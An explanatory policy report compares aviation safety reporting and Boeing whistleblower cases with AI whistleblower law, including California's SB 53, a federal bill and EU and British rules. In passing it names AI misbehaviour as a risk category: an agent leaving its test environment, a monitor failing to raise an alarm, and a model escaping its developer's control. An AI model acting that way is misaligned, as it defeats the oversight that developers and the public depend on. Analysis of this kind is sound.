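On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

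Pilots had good reason not to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, the space agency, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works:

1. A pilot who has, say, dropped below their assigned altitude sends NASA a form describing what happened. Mechanics, controllers, cabin crew and anyone else can do the same. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
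2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. Otherwise, NASA may contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. An analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter or other people in the report.
5. NASA alerts organisations that can fix a serious hazard, and puts a selection of the reports in a public database.

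The FAA cannot use these reports to punish anyone, but if it learns of the altitude error from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. It will not impose a fine or suspension if the error was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the pilot's first violation in five years. The pilot must also show that they reported the error within ten days, which they can do with the stamped strip.

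NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. Researchers and journalists can search the database, but they can't use it to work out how common a problem is, because people choose what to report and NASA does not verify each account.

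The reports helped to expose the hazard of distraction in the cockpit. Early reports described crews missing altitudes and instructions because they were chatting, doing paperwork or answering calls from the cabin. A single report would have suggested a careless crew, but a large number of them pointed to a habit that a rule could change. In 1981 the FAA banned non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, including most flying below 10,000 feet.

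### Company, union and regulator

NASA's system protects people from the regulator, but its only protection from an employer is keeping the reporter's name secret. The airlines' own programmes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs, protect employees from both. The company, the FAA and usually a union sign one agreement, and each appoints a member of a committee that reviews employees' reports. More than 500 aviation organisations have signed such agreements, according to Air Facts Journal.

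The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) requires the committee to decide by consensus whether to accept a report and what to do about it. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the employee. The company may not use the report to discipline anyone, though it can act on evidence it obtained some other way. The committee excludes reports of reckless or deliberate violations, crime, falsification, or drug or alcohol use.

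Suppose a mechanic realises after a shift that they fitted the wrong bolt. The manager on the committee may see carelessness, while the union's member may know that the store keeps two nearly identical bolts in neighbouring bins. The committee could recommend retraining the mechanic and moving the bins apart. The company can refuse to move the bins, but the programme's manager must record the reason.

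The union therefore contributes a vote, knowledge of how people do the work, and a representative the company doesn't choose. It can also withdraw from the programme. In 2008 the pilots' union at American Airlines accused the company of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, and sought stronger job protection for pilots who reported errors. The programme, a model for other carriers, ended after 14 years, NBC DFW reported. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008) blamed both sides for letting it lapse during contract talks. They restored it in March 2009 (Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009)).

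Together, the pilots could threaten to shut down a programme that American and the FAA both valued, whereas a single employee who distrusted a company hotline could only stop using it. But that power also means a dispute over pay or discipline can cut off safety reports, and the FAA lets any party withdraw at any time for any reason.

The public learns less from these programmes than from NASA's because federal rules shield the reports from disclosure. Contractors' staff are covered only if their employer's contract with the airline provides for it. In any AI version, data workers would need a similar contract clause to be covered.

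### What Boeing's staff knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019.

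Several people at Boeing had seen parts of the problem years earlier. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing kept assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to lower speeds.

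Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, had asked the FAA to leave the software out of pilots' manuals. That November he discovered in a simulator that the software operated at low speeds, and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors said he then failed to correct what he had told the FAA. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him. In a 2021 agreement to avoid prosecution, Boeing had already accepted responsibility for misleading the FAA and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

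The FAA missed all this partly because it delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer. A House committee reported in 2020 that several of these employees at Boeing knew about the 2012 test, but it found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

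Pilots couldn't report software they had never heard of. After the Lion Air crash, some complained to NASA about the MAX. One captain called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", in a report that The Dallas Morning News found in the public database after the second crash. Some other reports probably described a different fault, because they involved the autopilot and the software worked only when the autopilot was off. Readers of the database could learn that pilots were poorly informed, but not about the test results and engineers' doubts inside Boeing.

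### AIR21, Barnett and Salehpour

Aviation's main whistleblower law, AIR21, has since 2000 protected employees who tell their employer or the federal government about a suspected breach of aviation safety rules. Employees who face retaliation have 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, and need to show only that their report contributed to the retaliation. The law originally covered airlines and their contractors, so a Boeing employee might have had to argue that a manufacturer counted as a contractor. In December 2020 Congress explicitly extended the law to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers.

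AIR21 protects only reports of violations, but this limit matters less in aviation than in AI because the FAA's rules are so detailed. For example, they require manufacturers to show that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, so an engineer who knew about the 2012 test could have argued that the design broke a rule.

John Barnett, a quality manager at the South Carolina factory that builds the 787, used AIR21 before the extension. He alleged that workers fitted substandard parts, some taken from scrap bins, and that a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems in one test failed. In 2017 the FAA confirmed part of his account, finding that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 defective parts, and ordered the company to act. Boeing denied fitting unsafe parts and said it had removed faulty oxygen bottles before they reached any aircraft.

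Barnett also accused Boeing of damaging his career and driving him to retire, which Boeing denied. He filed his retaliation complaint in January 2017, and it was still before an administrative judge when he died in March 2024, partway through giving evidence. The police concluded that he had killed himself. His family sued Boeing over his death, and the company settled in 2025. Whatever the merits of Barnett's claim, seven years is far too long for a protection meant to reassure people who are deciding whether to speak.

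In April 2024, Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told the New York Times and then a Senate subcommittee that workers had forced sections of the 787's body together without properly filling the gaps, which could weaken the aircraft over time. He said managers excluded him from meetings, moved him to another programme and threatened him. Boeing called his claims about the structure inaccurate, citing tests equivalent to 165,000 flights that found no fatigue, and said it prohibited retaliation.

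Salehpour urged the FAA to ground the 787. The FAA opened an investigation but did not ground the plane. It had known about gaps for years, and Boeing had halted most deliveries between 2021 and 2022 while changing its methods. The gaps were therefore real, and the dispute was over whether they were dangerous and whether the changes had worked. Outsiders can't judge either question without the measurements and test data.

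An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated safety work had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. The FAA later accused a Boeing employee of pressing a colleague who worked on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had found did not meet standards. Boeing paid a $3.1 million penalty in 2026 for this and other violations (Reuters, *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, 2026). The FAA has meanwhile been returning some certification powers to Boeing. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that the transport department's inspector general is now examining how the agency supervises manufacturers.

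### Boeing's engineers ask for the airlines' system

On 31 January 2024, weeks after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, the engineers' union SPEEA asked Boeing to join it and the FAA in a three-party programme. According to *Status report* (Plunkett and Anderson, 2024), a memo by two union officials, Boeing's leaders considered union involvement unnecessary, and the company's counterproposal would have limited the role of both the union and the regulator. The memo also reports that employees doubted the anonymity of Speak Up, the company's own reporting channel.

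SPEEA also alleged that two members who worked on the FAA's behalf received damaging performance reviews after insisting that Boeing re-examine engineering work on the 777 and 787. Boeing said its investigators had found no retaliation. The union asked the NLRB to make Boeing hand over the report it had sent to the FAA. If the union had sat on a three-party committee, it might have learned what Boeing told the regulator without filing a legal complaint.

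Boeing's August 2026 offer to its engineers included a smaller version, which SPEEA's *2026 Prof and Tech Contract Summary* (2026) describes as a committee of Boeing and the union to which members could bring safety issues without fear of reprisal. Members rejected that offer and approved a later one on 1 October (KIRO 7's *SPEEA members approve Boeing contracts with 10% raises after rejecting earlier offer* (2026)). A two-party committee could help with ordinary faults, but the company would still control what the FAA heard, which was the most important weakness in the case of the 737 MAX.

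### What AI companies lack

The near miss before TWA 514 has a close parallel in AI. OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach that other companies testing similar agents could have used, but nobody had a duty to pass them on.

The AI field has no settled definition of an incident. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two public databases, one that accepts "incidents and controversies" and another, the AI Incident Database, that accepts actual or near harms. In May 2024 they held 905 and 657 entries respectively, in different formats. Neither offers any incentive to report. The AI Incident Database collects events that have appeared in the news, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), so it is unlikely to contain what only an insider knows.

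AI also has no single regulator that could encourage reports by waiving a serious penalty. Pilots report partly because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licence. AI researchers have no licence to lose and mostly fear their employer, so a copy of NASA's system would protect them from a penalty they don't face. They would need protection from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidentiality agreements. The three-party agreements are a better model for this because the employer gives up some of its power to punish. Few AI companies have a union to sign with, but the FAA's rules also allow an employee group to send a representative, and AI staff could elect one.

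Airlines also have a stronger common interest in safety than AI companies do. A crash at one airline frightens passengers at all of them, and pilots die in the crashes they cause. AI companies share some risks, because one company's disaster could bring new rules for everyone. But they are racing one another, the harm often falls on outsiders, and an honest account of a near miss may reveal how a model works.

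Reports from AI companies would also be harder to anonymise. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but a report of a strange result from an unreleased model may could only have come from a team of five. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests replacing narratives with categories broad enough to each contain many reports. This would protect people better but remove much of the detail that makes NASA's reports useful. A secure office could keep the full account and publish only the category until other companies had reported something similar.

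Several proposals borrow from aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites NASA's system to show how confidentiality encourages reports, and *Certified Safe* (2024) cites three others. Kris Shrishak, in *How to Deal with an AI Near-Miss*, wants AI developers to learn from near misses as aviation does. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase propose combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. John Croxton and colleagues, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, want Congress to create a voluntary national reporting hub, probably at the government's standards institute. The institute has no power to punish AI companies, so it would have some of NASA's neutrality, but Congress would still have to protect the people who reported.

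*Beyond Training* (2026) argues for keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach fell well short of this because OpenAI had so much control over it. European aviation law requires people to report certain events, but it also requires authorities to remove identities from the reports and treat reporters fairly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach for the incident reports that the EU's AI Act requires from companies.

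Few governments have a system close to this for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Some American states now require large developers to report serious incidents, but those reports come from the company, as Boeing's did.

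A confidential reporting system for AI would probably work best for surprises, such as an agent leaving its test environment or a monitor failing to raise an alarm, because engineers and managers both want to know what went wrong. It would help much less with a danger that managers have already accepted. Meta's staff approved the chatbot rules that allowed romantic conversations with children, and Boeing decided that one sensor was enough. An employee who objects to such a decision is accusing the company, and needs a whistleblower law that covers the danger and a regulator able to act on the report.

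## Laws written for AI workers, tested on the cases

California's SB 53, the first American statute aimed at AI companies' whistleblowers, protects warnings about dangers that no law forbids, but it covers only catastrophic dangers and a small group of staff. A broader federal bill had not passed by early December 2026. European and British laws let some workers take evidence to the press, which no American AI law or bill allows.

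### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company may not punish a "covered employee" for giving information to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53's safety rules or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

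A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The AI model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach would have had to argue that something far worse could have happened.

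The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier versions of the bill would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who did this work. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final definition probably excludes an engineer who trains models and notices a danger by chance, so Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have qualified.

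The protection for reporting breaches of SB 53 may benefit more people. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that skips a test promised in its framework now breaks state law, however small the danger, whereas before it would only have broken a promise. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, and SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, preserves this protection for employees outside its own definition.

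Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. They must update the employee who made the report every month and inform officers and directors every quarter, except any who are accused in the report. A court can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised yearly figures on covered employees' reports. Outsiders will then have some idea of how often staff use the law, but will probably learn little about any particular AI system.

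### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts similar safety duties on large developers but contains no whistleblower protection. Legislators dropped an early section on employees. The omission matters less because the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, is broader than California's. It protects current and former employees, and individual contractors, who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or posing a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may tell a supervisor or a public body, but must usually give the employer a chance to fix the problem before going to a public body.

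Illinois's general Whistleblower Act also covers warnings about serious but lawful dangers, so AI workers there do not have to rely on SB 315, the state's 2026 law on frontier developers. SB 315's main new requirement is annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). For now, a safety researcher in Manhattan or Chicago who warns officials about such a danger has more protection than one in San Francisco.

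### The EU directive and the AI Act

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Since 2 August 2026 the list has included the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive covers employees, self-employed contractors, volunteers, job applicants, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. Once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove it acted for another reason.

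The directive covers reports of legal breaches, not of dangers that break no law, but many dangers are breaches under the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. An employee who knew that managers had ignored an alarming test result could often report this as a failure to reduce a risk.

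The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and answer the office's questions through a secure inbox. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco could also send a report, but European law would probably not protect their job, so they would have to rely on anonymity for protection.

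Unlike American law, the directive also protects people who go public, including through the press, in any of these situations:

- they have reported to an authority, with or without telling their employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time, which normally means three months;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest;
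- they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

A whistleblower who meets these conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, provided they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An employer cannot use a waiver or an arbitration clause to remove these rights.

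### British law and the limits on NDAs

British workers can report a danger to health or safety even if it doesn't involve a breach of the law. They must reasonably believe that their information shows the danger and that disclosing it is in the public interest. They may tell their employer, a lawyer or a listed regulator.

The conditions are stricter for telling anyone else, including a journalist. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not act for personal gain. Normally they must also have already raised the matter with the employer or regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A tribunal decides whether it was reasonable to tell that person. Compensation has no upper limit.

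The limits on non-disclosure agreements that the British government was pursuing in November 2026 would give little extra protection to an AI researcher worried about a model. They build on the Employment Rights Act 2025, which, once the relevant section is in force, will void terms that stop workers from alleging harassment or discrimination. Such a law would be more useful to someone like Sarah Wynn-Williams, who accuses a former supervisor of harassment.

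### Where the proposals in Congress stand

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

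A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court, with a jury, if the department took more than 180 days to decide. The worker would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. The bill sets an outer limit of six years for most court cases, but it uses the complaint procedure from the aviation law AIR21, which has a 90-day deadline. A worker who waited a year to complain might therefore never get to court. Congress could fix this by writing a longer deadline into the bill.

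The bill has had wide support but made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that backed it in a letter to the Senate committee handling the bill. More than a year later, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as introduced.

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. A version of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The amendment was not yet law, and it is unclear whether it survived the negotiations.

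That same June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors Grassley's bill in the House, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. In July they introduced a narrower bill based on the draft, the FRONTIER Act. ARI, a group that supports whistleblower protection, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that this version gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

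Lawmakers introduced the FRONTIER Act the week the public learned of the Hugging Face breach. Its co-sponsor Erin Houchin argued that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would make developers report serious incidents, but employees who thought their company was hiding one would have to rely on another law for protection.

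Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. The defence bill is therefore the only realistic way to pass a federal law for AI whistleblowers before then.

The table compares the main texts. Sayidali and colleagues supply the draft's entries on recipients, belief and arbitration.

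| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft | EU directive | British law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force | Bill; similar text proposed for the defence bill | Never introduced in full | In force; covers the AI Act since August 2026 | In force |
| **Who** | Frontier developers' staff responsible for serious safety risks | Current and former employees; independent contractors | Employees; independent contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, applicants | Employees, agency staff, some contractors |
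| **What** | Breaches of SB 53; dangers from catastrophic risks | Breaches of federal law involving AI; poor responses to serious dangers; security lapses | Breaches of federal AI law | Breaches of listed EU laws | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to health or safety |
| **To whom** | State attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Managers and outside authorities | Employer or authorities; the public on conditions | Employer, lawyer or regulator; anyone else on conditions |
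| **Belief** | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief; stricter for the press |
| **Remedies** | Court orders, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Set by each country; employer must disprove retaliation | Uncapped compensation |
| **Contracts and arbitration** | Contracts cannot block covered reports; silent on arbitration | No waiver or forced arbitration | No forced arbitration | No waiver or forced arbitration | Terms blocking protected disclosures are void |

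### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

The wording in Grassley's bill comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and a busy road less safe, and the government dismissed her. An appeals court said in 2010 that judges should consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. Chambers won her job back the following year.

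By this test, a useful warning identifies how the harm would happen and roughly who would suffer it. An engineer who reports that a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and that the company plans to release it next week, has a strong case. Coxon's warning that companies are racing towards superintelligence describes a very serious harm, but includes little that would help a court judge how likely it is or when it would happen. Sayidali and colleagues stress that courts have not required a catastrophe, which makes this standard much broader than SB 53's. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* adds that both SB 53 and Grassley's bill go beyond most existing law.

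### The gaps its supporters see

Grassley's bill differs from the older standard in protecting reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so a worker may have to show both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that Congress should delete this condition, because nobody knows what counts as an appropriate response and an employer could point to any cosmetic measure. The problem may be smaller than they suggest, since the bill would still protect a worker who reasonably but mistakenly believed the response was inadequate. But someone deciding whether to risk their career would have no court rulings to guide them.

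The bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected report, but would not punish the company for writing an agreement that deters people from reporting. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by Congress's audit office, which found that broad agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them. They want a rule like the SEC's ban on impeding tips, so that writing such an agreement would itself be an offence.

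Another gap is that courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose such an engineer wins a case two years after being dismissed, having lost about $1.1 million. If the court counts only salary, doubled back pay comes to about $1.1 million, which only replaces the lost pay. If it counts equity too, the award is about $2.2 million. These figures leave out any vested equity that the company might cancel or refuse to let the engineer sell.

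The bill also leaves out evaluators. A researcher at an independent testing organisation may see that a developer has misreported results, but the developer is not the researcher's "employer" under the bill because it doesn't pay them. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

Their other proposals address the pressures on AI staff more directly. A foreign worker whose visa was at risk because of retaliation could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. A company that retaliated could be fined up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue. Dismissal within 90 days of a report would count as retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. The proposals would also protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal. They would cover people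 who report breaches of state AI laws too, since the states have moved faster than Congress.

### Objections from companies and sceptics

Grassley's bill protects only reports to officials, Congress and people inside the company, so companies' argument that whistleblower laws could expose trade secrets is a weak objection to it. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) doubts that banning retaliation against workers who make such reports could significantly hinder innovation. It notes that Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, a libertarian-minded commentator, reacted favourably to bills such as SB 53, although both usually put innovation first.

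A better objection is that an employee who expects to be dismissed could report a danger first and then claim retaliation. The proposed 90-day presumption would make this more tempting. It would also work badly for AI safety teams, whose job is to report dangers. A researcher who raises a concern every month is always within 90 days of the last one, so a company would have to justify almost any dismissal from the team. Congress could avoid this by applying the presumption only to reports made outside a worker's ordinary duties, but that would deny it to safety researchers, who know most about the dangers.

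The simpler wording seems better, although the requirement about an appropriate response has a better justification than its critics allow. Developers deliberately look for dangerous abilities before releasing a model, so finding one during a test does not show that anybody has done wrong. But whistleblower law protects the person who reports and doesn't punish the company for the danger, and an employee who reports a problem that managers are already fixing does them little harm.

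The proposal to protect evaluators should be narrower. As written, it might cover a business customer who signed an agreement to try an unreleased model, even if that customer also competed with the developer. Limiting it to people who have access for safety testing or auditing would address most of this concern.

The dispute over state law is harder to resolve. Obernolte wants one national standard instead of separate state rules. A uniform rule would also benefit workers, whose rights now depend on which office they work in. But the June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at AI development. National Whistleblower Center (2025) had already warned Congress that removing state AI laws would remove protection for whistleblowers.

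Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would make the leading state protections national standards. That was only partly true. The draft would have covered more workers than SB 53, but it would have protected only reports of violations, whereas SB 53 also protects reports of catastrophic dangers that no law forbids. General laws such as New York's would have stayed in force. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks its effect on state law would make it harmful overall.

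### The engineer with the test log

SB 53 does not protect the engineer whose pendant-alarm software dismissed 40 of 1,000 calls from people who had fallen, because the company isn't a frontier developer. The report would also fall outside the law's threshold, which applies to harm from a single incident. If the software missed 4 percent of 10,000 falls a year, 400 people could be left waiting for help, but each fall would be a separate incident with one victim. The Great American AI Act draft would not have protected the engineer either, because the company broke no law.

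Grassley's bill would probably protect the engineer for taking the log to a regulator, a member of Congress or a manager, because the danger has a known cause, quiet speech, and an identifiable group of victims. The company might argue that it responded appropriately by telling customers to speak up. It might also argue that the alarm is a "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, which the bill excludes from its definition of an artificial system. The second argument looks weak because the bill's examples of such products are word processors and map navigation, whereas the main purpose of this software is to sort calls.

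The engineer would already be protected in New York, Illinois, Britain or Ireland for reporting the danger to the authorities. Irish law goes further than the EU directive, which would protect the engineer only for reporting a breach of EU law. The AI Act classes software that sorts emergency calls as high-risk, and this product may well fall into that category, but the duties for such systems do not apply until December 2027. Until then, an engineer protected only by the directive would probably have to identify a breach of product safety law.

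### Kokotajlo and the three researchers

None of these laws would clearly have protected Daniel Kokotajlo when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024 and then criticised the company in public. If his job made him a covered employee, SB 53 would have stopped OpenAI from using the agreement to block covered reports to officials, but the company could still have used it to forbid public criticism. Grassley's bill forbids retaliation against former employees, but OpenAI threatened Kokotajlo's equity because he would not sign, not because he had reported a danger to the government. A rule against agreements that discourage reports would have dealt with the threat more directly, although OpenAI could have complied by adding an exception for reports to officials.

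Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni may have a claim under SB 53, but not for talking to outside evaluators. Korbak and Balesni worked on keeping AI models' reasoning readable, and a model that evades its developer's control is one of SB 53's catastrophic risks. If either of them warned managers that a new design created such a risk, or that OpenAI was breaking its safety framework, the warning could be a protected report. Whoever gave the warning would then have to show that it contributed to their dismissal.

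OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects sharing information with METR or Redwood Research, because both are private organisations. Gitau and colleagues' amendment on evaluators would protect a METR researcher who reported OpenAI to the government, but not an OpenAI researcher who confided in METR. Wang's case fits these laws even less well, because OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She would need evidence that this was a pretext and that a protected report was part of the real reason.

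### A data worker in Nairobi

SB 53 doesn't protect a Kenyan labeller employed by a contractor, because it covers only the developer's own employees. The federal bill's definition of an employer includes contractors and subcontractors, so it could protect a labeller in Texas from the contractor that paid them. For the bill to protect a labeller in Kenya, a court would probably need clear evidence that Congress meant it to apply abroad, and the bill contains none. The bill also wouldn't stop an AI company from ending its contract with the contractor, as Meta did with Sama, since the AI company doesn't pay the labellers directly.

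The EU directive comes closest. A labeller in Nairobi who had evidence that a European company was breaking the AI Act could report it through the AI Office's tool. Since a European court could do little to save a job in Kenya, the labeller's best protection is anonymity, which may be hard to keep if the project team was small.

### Telling a journalist or a researcher

No American text in the table protects a worker who gives evidence to a journalist, an academic or an archive. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect disclosures of unclassified information to the press, researchers or the public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. They present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could innovate freely while their staff could still warn the public. That would work only if someone had the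 power to act on the warnings.

The EU directive can protect a worker who gives evidence to a newspaper or puts it in an open archive, if the conditions for going public are met. It is less clear whether the directive protects a worker who shows the same file privately to an academic, who is neither an authority nor the public. British law is more flexible because a tribunal can consider whether the recipient was a reasonable choice. A DeepMind researcher in London who had already warned managers about a danger to health might therefore be able to consult an outside expert lawfully.

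Federal employees already have protection for going straight to the public in some circumstances, although Gitau and colleagues describe such protection as unprecedented in the United States. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was removing marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The government dismissed him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not specifically prohibit his disclosure, so he could claim whistleblower protection. A government scientist who tests AI models could likewise tell a reporter about a substantial and specific danger, as long as this revealed no trade secrets or classified information, but an OpenAI researcher who did the same would have no such protection.
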